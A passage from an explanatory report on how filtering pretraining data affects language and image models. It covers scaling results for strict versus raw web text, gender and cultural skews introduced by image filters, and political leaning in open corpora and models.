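But the models trained on random pages never ran out of new text. Judging by the average page length, the whole German collection holds about 385 billion tokens, so even the longest run on random pages covered only about half of it. The study is good evidence for strict filtering when compute is the limit, but Aynetdinov and colleagues did not test what happens when a developer has enough compute to go through all 385 billion tokens several times. They also did not test for toxicity or bias, and they note that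 repeated exposure might amplify biases in educational text.

More variety still helped a little. For another model, the researchers added 6 billion tokens of news to the strict set and trained for slightly longer. The benchmark average rose from 44.1% to 44.5%, and the score on passages from novels rose from 42.8% to 44.7%.

### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues measured how much of Common Crawl the usual filters remove because they wanted to find out whether developers need those filters at all. They couldn't train on the whole archive, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and treated each as the entire web. They then trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on the raw sample and on filtered versions of it, repeating the data many times if necessary. For each version, they looked for the lowest loss they could reach with any model size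 and any length of training.

The main comparison used the 670-million-token sample and five filters: the English filter, the repetition filter, the common-word rule, the full set of RefinedWeb rules, and the DCLM-Baseline recipe. Raw text gave the worst results of the six datasets with little compute, but the best with enough compute. For models with at least 330 million parameters, training on raw text eventually gave a lower loss than training on any filtered version, and this happened sooner for larger models. For the smallest model, raw text apparently would never have overtaken four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training.

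This result is more surprising because the models were tested on clean text, mostly in English. The researchers averaged the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of educational texts written by a language model. The English filter would reject most of the raw sample, yet a model trained on that sample became better at predicting clean English than models trained only on the cleaner pages. Results on three simple question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

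The strict filter may have lost because it left so little text, about 14 million tokens (2.1% of 670 million). The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. The raw text still did better, as did the loosely filtered versions.

### Shuffled words and random strings

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk text to the raw sample to find out how bad text can be before it does harm. They made the first kind by inventing 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and combining them at random into documents. They made the second by taking additional pages from Common Crawl and scrambling the order of the words on each page.

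Both kinds of junk hurt the 15-million-parameter model, however long it trained, but did much less harm to larger models. With random strings, the gap in results between the polluted and original samples shrank as models grew, and a small dose (20% of the sample's size) even improved results slightly. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with scrambled pages than without them, except at the largest dose, eight times the size of the original sample. At that dose, it was still behind after 100 billion tokens, though it was improving.

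The scrambled pages still contained some information, and they were made from pages that the model would otherwise never have seen. For example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together. The test with scrambled pages therefore shows that a large model can extract information from terrible text. The test with random strings is better evidence that it can ignore text that contains no information.

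Scrambling did have one lasting drawback. The model trained on scrambled pages lost its advantage when predicting the first word of a document, because no earlier text showed whether the document was scrambled. This hardly matters in practice, since people rarely use a language model to guess how a document begins.

### Why model size matters

A simple mathematical model suggests why small models suffer from junk and large ones don't. Suppose that the training data mixes several tasks, some useful and some not, and that the model can always tell from the input which task it is facing. The model is a linear one that can represent at most r independent patterns. Mohri and colleagues prove that the lowest error it can reach is

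lowest error = (σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …) + unavoidable noise

Here the σ² values, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much each pattern contributes to the data. The model learns the r largest patterns and misses the rest.

For example, suppose that two useful patterns contribute 5 and 3, and a junk pattern contributes 4. A model with room for two patterns will learn the 5 and the 4, so the junk displaces the useful 3, and filtering out the junk would help. A model with room for three patterns learns all of them, so the junk does no harm. If the junk becomes more common, its contribution increases, and it is more likely to displace a useful pattern in a small model but makes no difference to a large one.

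This explains why the harm disappears, but not why unfiltered text gives better results. The proof assumes unlimited data, and under that assumption a large enough model does equally well with or without the filter. The advantage of raw text must therefore come from the shortage of data. After a number of passes, a model has nothing new to learn from the filtered set, but the rejected pages still contain new information.

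### From ten billion tokens to all of Common Crawl

The results on small samples matter to developers only if they also hold for much larger ones. Mohri and colleagues studied this by comparing raw text with text filtered only by the RefinedWeb rules. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text overtook the best result from filtered text after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample, and ten passes through the 10-billion-token one. A sample about 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training. For a model with 80 million parameters, raw text could overtake filtered text on the smallest sample but not on the largest. Larger models needed far fewer passes.

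The researchers used these crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl archive to beat the filtered version. They measured compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), using the standard approximation of six FLOP per parameter per training token. They made one estimate with the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 600, and another with the number of passes fixed at four. Both came out near 10³⁰ FLOP.

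That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they cite for the largest known training runs, and ten times the size of the runs predicted by 2030 in a forecast they cite. The two estimates are close, but they imply very different training runs. At exactly 10³⁰ FLOP, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on about 42 passes through the archive, while the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters trained on four passes.

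The projection is a rough guide at best, because it extends a line fitted to samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times larger, which will contain a much higher proportion of duplicates. The researchers also saw the loss start to rise again in some very long runs, so the crossing might never happen for a model that is too small. They made no such projection for DCLM-Baseline, the stricter filter that developers are more likely to use. It leaves much less text than the RefinedWeb rules, so a very large model would exhaust that text sooner.

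### How the best filter depends on compute

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different amounts of training relative to the amount of text. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) had already made this argument in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* for models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied the filter used to build LAION, a public dataset, keeping the tenth of pairs whose captions best fit their images. When models were trained on 128 million examples in total, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million examples, when each filtered pair had appeared about 35 times, the unfiltered data gave better results.

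They explain this with a half-life. In their formula, the error falls as a power of the number of examples seen, and the size of the exponent, b, measures how useful the data is. Each repeat makes an example less useful:

usefulness after k repeats = b × (½)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves the usefulness. They estimated b at 0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. If the half-life were four repeats, the best pairs would be down to 0.09 on their fifth appearance, and a developer would do better to bring in new pairs from the fourth tenth. In their data this switch did happen after about four passes. The best cutoff therefore moved from the top 10% for short training runs to the top 20% for medium ones and the top 30% for long ones.

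Several 2026 papers found a similar pattern in text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed high-scoring pages with ordinary web text and varied the cutoff. The top 5% of pages gave the best results until about 5 billion tokens of training, when the top 10% overtook them. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. The researchers measured loss on the same examples that define a good page for the classifier, so the strictest cutoff was a bad choice for long training even by the filter's own standard.

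In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula that predicts loss from text quality and the number of repeats. In two of their runs with 850-million-parameter models, repeating the best 5% of pages 16 times gave about the same loss early on as repeating them ten times, but a higher loss at the end. For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the best recipe they found took half of its tokens from the top 5% of pages, 49% from the next 15%, and almost nothing from the rest. At that scale, their formula supports a moderately strict filter rather than training on everything.

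Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two extremes in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. A small model did better with one pass through raw Common Crawl than with 32 passes through the filtered DCLM-Baseline, but with equal numbers of passes the filtered text was always better. They conclude that something between the two extremes would probably beat both.

The table compares the length of training in these experiments, measured in passes through the less filtered text.

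| Experiment | Strict set, as a share of the looser one | Passes through the looser text | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aynetdinov and colleagues, German | About 5% of pages | About a quarter to a half | Strict |
| Fang and colleagues, English | About 10% | 1 | Strict |
| Jha and colleagues, English | Under 3% | 1 | Loose |
| Goyal and colleagues, images | About 10% | Up to about 3.5 | Strict |
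| Goyal and colleagues, images | About 10% | More than about 3.5 | Loose |
| Mohri and colleagues, 10-billion-token sample | 13% | Up to about 10 | Strict |
| Mohri and colleagues, 10-billion-token sample | 13% | More than about 10 | Loose |

The strict set does well until a model has gone through it too many times. That limit depends on the model's size and settings and on the filter's quality, so the crossing points in the table aren't interchangeable.

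Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which save compute by passing each token through only a few of many specialised parts. Jha and colleagues found that these models overfit sooner than ordinary ones. Their smallest ordinary models showed little harm at eight repeats of the same text, while mixtures of experts that used the same number of parameters for each token began to get worse at four repeats and fell behind the ordinary models at 32. Randomly switching off parts of the model during training reduced the problem but never made repeated text as good as new text. Mohri and colleagues tested only ordinary models. Mixtures of experts would stop benefiting from a strictly filtered set after fewer repeats, which favours looser filters, but they would also be harmed more by the many passes through raw text that the crossing can require.

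The crossing comes much earlier when there is little text. With the 10-billion-token sample, a billion-parameter model reached it at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute used in the largest known runs. A loose filter might therefore be better for a language with only 10 billion tokens of web text, even on a university's budget. This is an extrapolation, since the samples came from the whole archive rather than one small language. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering still helped in Spanish and Chinese, raising average accuracy by about two percentage points. But its models saw each token at most twice in those languages, too few repetitions for the filtered text to lose its value.

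Developers also don't have to use one cutoff for everything. When Sedova and colleagues mixed a small collection with plenty of new general text, the best number of repeats for the small collection rose to between 15 and 20. Repetition could therefore help with kinds of writing that are too scarce on the web, but it can't make up for an extreme shortage. Even 20 repeats of the public collection of African American Language interviews would be only about 0.001% of a corpus the size of DCLM-Baseline.

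### False statements and other things the tests missed

A large model can learn to ignore random letters because they look nothing like ordinary text. A false statement in fluent prose is harder to ignore. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that a model that sees "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it. They give a formula for when a filter would help. Suppose a share P of the documents relevant to a question supports the right answer, and the model believes each answer in proportion to its support. After filtering, the probability it gives to the right answer is

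P / (P + (1 − P) × w/r)

where w is the share of wrong documents that the filter keeps and r is the share of right ones. If 80% of the documents are right and the filter keeps 20% of those and 10% of the wrong ones, the probability rises to 89%. If it keeps 10% of both, the probability stays at 80%, even though the filter has discarded nine tenths of the text. If it keeps 5% of the right documents and 10% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones have a more polished style, the probability falls to 67%.

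A filter therefore improves accuracy only if it keeps a larger share of the true statements than of the false ones on the same question. Filters that score style or subject may not do this. The copy of GPT-3's classifier gave almost the same scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, which suggests a ratio of w to r close to 1 for news. Removing such a filter would add false and true statements in about the same proportion as in the filtered data.

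To gauge whether the raw web contains enough falsehood to matter, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from MMLU exam questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, university biology and medical genetics, the search found 12 to 16 supporting pages for every contradicting one. In world religions, it found no contradicting pages.

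This is reassuring about those four subjects, but the researchers looked for subjects with very rare keywords to make the search practical. People write far fewer false pages about obscure terms in genetics than about vaccines, elections or miracle diets, where a popular mistake can outnumber the correction. The researchers call their search very brief. They also used an archive from before 2023, which contains little text written by AI, and they don't know whether the growing amount of such text will do harm.

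The tests also barely measure the other criteria. C4 and FineWeb-Edu contain very little African American Language, so a model's loss on them hardly depends on how well it handles the dialect. Raw text would presumably help more with dialects and personal writing than with the clean English in the tests, because it contains much more of them than filtered text does. None of these studies measured this, nor did they measure political slant or stereotypes. Mohri and colleagues also did no post-training, although the experiments with 4chan posts suggest that the effects of post-training can depend on the pretraining data.

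Training on everything also wouldn't make a corpus representative of the population. It would remove the distortions that filters add, but not those already on the web, such as the small share of women among people named on web pages.

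## Image filters that removed women and non-Western scenes

Image filters can add to the imbalances already on the web. OpenAI described an early case in 2022, when it released DALL·E 2, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. Its filters for sexual and violent images removed a larger share of the images of women than of men, and a model trained on the rest drew fewer women. OpenAI reduced the problem by giving some of the remaining images more weight. Later studies found that filters that check captions make models worse at recognising places outside the West.

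### The DALL·E 2 filter

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built classifiers to filter out graphic violence and sexual content. OpenAI started with a few hundred positive and negative examples of each, then had people label more images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. It set strict cutoffs because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

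To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and violent imagery, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, while the filtered copy drew almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested this was because the dataset may have contained more sexualised images of women than of men, and because the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The word list used to filter text for C4 also removes mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

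These percentages seem too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of images than from others, or the model may have amplified a small imbalance. OpenAI didn't publish the number of pictures it generated for the prompt, so chance may also have contributed.

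### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI wanted to restore the original proportions without putting the removed images back. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained another classifier to estimate which dataset each image came from. It then gave every image in the filtered dataset a weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

The classifier estimates the two probabilities, which add up to 1. Training multiplies the model's error on each image by that image's weight, so a weight of 2 has about the same effect as including the image twice.

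Suppose a dataset has 500 images of women and 500 of men, and a filter removes 300 of the images of women and 100 of the images of men. The share of images showing women falls from half to a third (200 of 600). The probability that an image of a woman came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one is therefore ½ / (½ + ⅓), or 0.6, which gives each of these images a weight of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The same calculation gives each image of a man a weight of 0.75. The 200 images of women then count as 300, and so do the 400 images of men, which restores the original balance.

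This only works if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that had learned exactly which images the filter removes would give all the remaining images the same weight, 0.6 in this example, and women would still make up a third of the total. A cruder one learns broad categories, so the remaining images of women get extra weight to compensate for the removed ones. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier, built on a small version of CLIP, its model for matching images with text.

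After OpenAI trained its filtered model further with these weights, the images the model generated for the problem prompts became much more like the unfiltered model's. The weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, but this is only a rough check because word counts don't show what the people in the images are doing.

Reweighting cannot restore a kind of image that the filter removed completely. If all 300 of the removed images of women showed swimmers, and the 200 that remained showed office workers, the weights would bring women back to half of the total. But the model would still never train on an image of a woman swimming, and it would train on women in offices more often than in the original data. If a few swimmers survived and the classifier recognised them as a separate category, they could get very large weights. The model would then train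 repeatedly on the same few pictures, which might encourage copying. OpenAI found in a separate test that the training images its earlier models reproduced all had many near-duplicates in the dataset.

The method also uses the unfiltered data as its standard. The model trained on that data already drew mostly male chief executives, so a perfect correction would reproduce that imbalance.

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against drawing women. In an early trial, the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female. DALL·E 3 differs from its predecessor in many ways, so the new filters may not be the reason. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider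 range of people. It chose diversity over representativeness, acknowledging that the results might not match the make-up of any particular culture or region.

### Filtering by caption

Another common kind of filter, used to build the LAION datasets, removes images whose captions don't describe them. In web datasets, the caption is usually the alt text, a description a web page provides for people who can't see the image. Many alt texts are useless because website owners leave them blank or fill them with words meant to attract search engines.

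CLIP converts an image and a caption into two vectors in the same space, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well the image and caption match. The filter keeps pairs that score above a cutoff. The cutoff for LAION-400M was 0.3, while the one for DataComp, a public competition in filtering image data, was set to keep the top 30% of pairs. But CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs with English text, so it can give a low score to an accurate caption in Telugu.

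*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied the DataComp filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs and compared what it kept with what it removed. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample, and the filter kept 48% of them. Since it kept 30% of pairs overall, it must have kept only about 20% of those in other languages. English captions therefore rose to about 57% of what remained. The filter also kept a larger share of pairs from websites with Western country domains than from those with non-Western domains. Among English captions alone, this gap was smaller and didn't appear in every comparison.

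The results for gender were mixed. In another sample, face-analysis software found 11,000 images with exactly one face. In these images, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards, so the women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. But among people who looked younger than 20, the filter kept a larger share of the girls and young women than of the boys and young men. It also kept 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women", about twice the overall rate.

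Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than those mentioning other identities, even though CLIP was not designed to detect offensive text. The filter also favoured some stereotypical combinations. Mentioning men made captions containing "technology" or "career" more likely to pass, and mentioning women did the same for captions containing "queen" or "valentines".

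Hong and colleagues point out that software can misjudge a person's gender or age, and that some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt text. If so, the filter would be removing bad captions as intended but still changing who appears in the dataset. They didn't train any models, so their study doesn't show how much these changes matter.

### Why standard benchmarks hid the loss

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the effect of keeping only English captions, a common step often used before or alongside CLIP filtering. They trained three models on each of three versions of a Google dataset: English captions only, captions in all languages, and captions in all languages with machine translations into English. Each model processed 10 billion image-caption pairs. The table shows average accuracy.

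| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects from 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Identifying a photo's country (GeoDE) | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding a picture's caption (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English-only models did best on ImageNet, which tests whether a model can name what a picture shows, and on COCO. Developers report these two tests most often, and most images in both come from a few Western countries. Across more than 40 models, better results on such benchmarks generally came with worse results on culturally diverse ones. As with African American Language, a developer who chose filters by these scores would have no reason to notice the loss. The developers of LAION and DataComp used benchmarks such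 as ImageNet to choose their CLIP cutoffs.

Even a more international benchmark can fail to reveal the problem. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions, but Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between their models on its English captions or on English translations of its captions in other languages. Tourists probably took most of the pictures from non-Western countries, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

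The size of the loss depends on the task. Translated captions from all languages improved recognition of household objects by only 1.4 percentage points, but of landmarks by 5.6. One English-only model identified Iran's Milad Tower as Canada's CN Tower. Dollar Street also records each household's income. The English-only models recognised 62.4% of objects from the richest homes and 29.9% from the poorest. Translated captions from all languages reduced this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4.

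Developers can get much of this benefit while losing little on the usual scores. When Pouget and colleagues trained a model on the translated data and switched to English-only data for the last sixth of training, it scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only models, and 45.9% on landmarks. Mixing the two datasets equally throughout training gave 69.7% and 48.3%, which is about four fifths of the gain on landmarks for a loss of 0.7 points on ImageNet. Developers could use the methods that learn mixing weights for text to look for similar compromises.

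### Training on 100 billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, measured the effect of CLIP filtering separately from that of language. They trained one model on 5 billion randomly chosen English pairs, and another on 5 billion English pairs selected by CLIP. They trained a third on 5 billion pairs selected by a different filter, which had learned to recognise matching captions from unfiltered web data. The table shows error rates after each model had processed 30 billion examples, including repeats.

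| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 Western-oriented tests | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| Landmarks | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| Identifying a photo's country (GeoDE) | 68.9% | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Average of six cultural tests | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |

The CLIP filter slightly improved the Western average but made the cultural average much worse, even though the comparison model also used only English captions. The other filter hurt the cultural average even more, so CLIP's training on English text can't be the only reason such filters hurt it.

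Most of the CLIP filter's cultural loss came from tests in which models had to identify where a photo was taken. On GeoDE, where models had to name everyday objects, the filter raised the error rate in every region, by 0.6 points for Africa, 0.8 for Europe and 1.4 for West Asia. The gap between the richest and poorest homes in Dollar Street was slightly smaller with the filter. These results come from one model per dataset, so small differences may be noise. They suggest that CLIP filtering mainly removes information that distinguishes countries, and are weaker evidence that it especially harms recognition of objects in poor homes.

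Wang and colleagues' main experiment tested whether more unfiltered data would help. They trained models on 10 billion or 100 billion different image-text pairs in many languages, but every model processed 100 billion examples. The larger dataset significantly improved results on the cultural tests (p = 0.002) but not on the Western ones (p = 0.9). A medium-sized model's accuracy at identifying the country of Dollar Street photos rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The largest model's accuracy at matching pictures with Telugu captions rose from 26.9% to 34.7%, although Telugu made up less than 0.04% of the web pages.

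More data didn't reduce gender bias. When the options were "male" and "female", the models labeled random ImageNet pictures "male" about 85% of the time, regardless of the dataset's size. In the filtering experiment, the imbalance between the two labels was less than half as large for the model trained on CLIP's selection as for the one trained on random pairs. This is surprising because Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering increased the surplus of male faces. But the imbalance varied a lot during training, so the final figure may overstate the improvement.

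Wang and colleagues reduced errors in rare languages by giving them more weight, increasing the shares of seven languages, including Telugu and Swahili, to 1% each. With the 100-billion-pair dataset, the average error in matching pictures and captions in those languages fell from 75.0% to 70.1%, while the error on Western tests rose from 26.9% to 27.6%. As with DALL·E 2, reweighting works only if the dataset still contains some of the material the developer wants to emphasise.

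### Filters for beauty

Some developers also select images that a model predicts people will like. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited one such model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images from 1 to 10. Stability AI pretrained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a dataset selected with this predictor. For later training, researchers often use a much smaller subset of images that score at least 6.5. Images with captions mentioning women were more likely than average to be in this subset, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely.

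DALL·E 2's filters did the opposite, removing more images of women than of men. A developer who used both kinds of filter might keep roughly the original proportion of women but have fewer pictures of women whom the predictor rates as plain. Counting words in captions, as OpenAI did, wouldn't reveal that change.

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. None of the 6,191 images from the department covering Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas did, nor did any of the 13,054 images of Islamic art. The researchers see this as a preference for Western taste, but none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images reached 6.5 either, while 60 Japanese woodblock prints did. The predictor seems to favour realistic flat pictures over photographs of objects, which puts cultures the museum represents mainly through objects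 at a disadvantage. About 60% of the images used to train the predictor came from an English-language photography contest.

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested whether the same predictor scores particular skin tones higher by lightening and darkening the skin in pictures of faces. With AI-generated faces, it gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. With 210 real faces, changes in either direction mostly lowered the score, and the small remaining difference favoured lighter skin. Changing the lightness of the rest of the picture instead had a similar effect, so the editing itself probably lowered the scores. An audit that used only generated faces would have got both the size and the direction of the bias wrong. The experiment can't rule out racial bias, because changing the lightness of a face doesn't change its features or hair.

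None of these studies tested a video model. Taylor and colleagues note that image developers now disclose much less about their training data. For example, the description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, lists only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". Outsiders can test whether a current model draws fewer women or confuses non-Western landmarks, but they can't tell whether filtering caused it. To find out, the developer would have to train the same model with and without the filter, as OpenAI did in 2022.

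## Political viewpoint and laws that ask for objective and diverse data

OpenAI could test its image filters because it had the data from before and after filtering. Outsiders who study political viewpoint have less data, but they can examine the few text corpora that developers publish in full. These corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and most models trained on them also lean left. China, the European Union and the United States have written accuracy, objectivity, diversity or representativeness into rules for AI. The rules mostly leave these terms undefined and contain no guidance on what a developer should do when these qualities conflict.

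### Left-leaning and right-leaning text in open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled four pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two mid-sized language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Neutral documents had no political content or took no clear side.

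| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3's main pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (end of Olmo 3's pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3's example answers (post-training) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3's preference pairs (post-training) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

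Only about one pretraining document in 20 leans left or right, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also showed a left-leaning imbalance in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

Strict filtering doesn't seem to be the cause. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, yet it has slightly less political text and a slightly more even balance. Ceron and colleagues describe The Pile and RefinedWeb as the least curated of the four pretraining corpora, and those two have the largest imbalances. But the corpora also draw on different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate what any filter did. The effect of a single filter follows a simple rule:

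ratio after filtering = ratio before filtering × (share of left-leaning documents kept / share of right-leaning documents kept)

A filter that kept 12% of Dolma 3's left-leaning documents and 10% of its right-leaning ones would raise the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents from 1.77 to about 2.1. To measure such an effect, researchers would have to label the same pages before and after filtering, which this study didn't do.

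The exact ratios are also uncertain. On a set of American news articles, the labelling models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so they may have undercounted the left. Neutral documents wrongly labelled as left- or right-leaning could matter even more, because the models labelled about 94% of Dolma 3's documents neutral. If they wrongly labelled 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning and another 1% as right-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of the documents labelled left-leaning and over 40% of those labelled right-leaning, and the true left-to-right ratio would be about 2.4 instead of 1.77. If the models mistook neutral text for left-leaning text more often than for right-leaning text, the true ratio could be lower than 1.77.

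### From the text to the model's positions

Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora with the models trained on them, on eight policy issues such as migration and welfare. For each issue, they calculated a corpus's stance as

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

For example, 300 documents in favour and 100 against would give a stance of 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement to each model 2,160 times, with varied wording, and scored the answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

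Models' political stances correlated with those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. In Olmo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training and rose only slightly afterwards. This fits the idea that a model's political positions come mostly from pretraining.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each figure is based on only eight issues, and the one for The Pile (0.66) isn't statistically significant. The pretraining corpora's stances also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether changing the data would change the model.

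Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They took two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and further trained copies of each on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, with hateful text removed. They then scored each copy with the political compass, a 62-statement quiz that gives social and economic scores from −10 to 10.

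Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same political direction as the text. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most changes were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

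The researchers also trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan copies to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples. Overall accuracy on one version of the task stayed between 88.3% and 88.8%, but the copies differed in how well they detected abuse against particular groups. The table shows their scores out of 100.

| Further training on | Hate against Black people | Against LGBTQ+ people | Against Christians | Against men | Against white people |
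|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit posts | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit posts | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities, and right-leaning ones at detecting hate against dominant groups. Their results mostly support this, but the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst at detecting hate against men. Many of the differences between models are only one or two points.

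Even small gaps matter if a developer uses such a model to filter a corpus. Two toxicity filters trained on identical labels could remove different text because their underlying models had trained on different news. This problem is separate from the subjectivity of the labels, and removing hateful text from the earlier training data doesn't prevent it.

Combining the four partisan copies raised accuracy at spotting misinformation to 90.9%, from 88.8% for the original RoBERTa. Feng and colleagues credit the variety of perspectives, but they didn't compare this result with that of four politically similar models. Combining models often improves accuracy whatever their political leanings.

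### Three meanings of objectivity

Out of every 1,000 documents in Dolma 3, about 38 lean left, 22 lean right and 940 are neutral. A developer who wanted to make a corpus like this more objective could do at least three things: remove all opinions, balance them, or apply the same selection rule to every document whatever its politics.

Accuracy and representativeness conflict when many people hold a false belief. Suppose foreign aid takes up 1% of a country's budget, but 60% of the population believe it takes up 25%. A corpus representative of the population's beliefs would contain many forum posts that state the higher figure as fact, while a perfectly accurate corpus would contain none.

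| Meaning of objectivity | What the developer does | Left-leaning and right-leaning documents kept | The forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinions | Removes everything that takes a side | 0 and 0 | Stays if it only states the figure |
| Balanced opinions | Removes 16 left-leaning documents | 22 and 22 | May well stay |
| Neutral selection rule | Applies the same accuracy test to everything | Depends on how many pass | Goes |

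Removing opinions from pretraining data would leave a model with little political argument to learn from, so it might be bad at recognising slant in writing. The choice of facts could also still be biased.

To balance opinions, a developer has to decide which opinions count as opposites. Equal totals of left- and right-leaning documents can hide large imbalances on particular issues. In the open corpora, left-leaning documents were more often about renewable energy, housing and minority rights, and right-leaning ones were more often about taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Equalising the totals would therefore also change the mix of subjects. Balancing makes little sense for questions of fact, since a balanced set of claims about the aid budget would give the false figure as much space as the true one. Ceron and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible because giving every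 opinion the same opportunity could mean including defences of Nazism, and they don't recommend equal shares.

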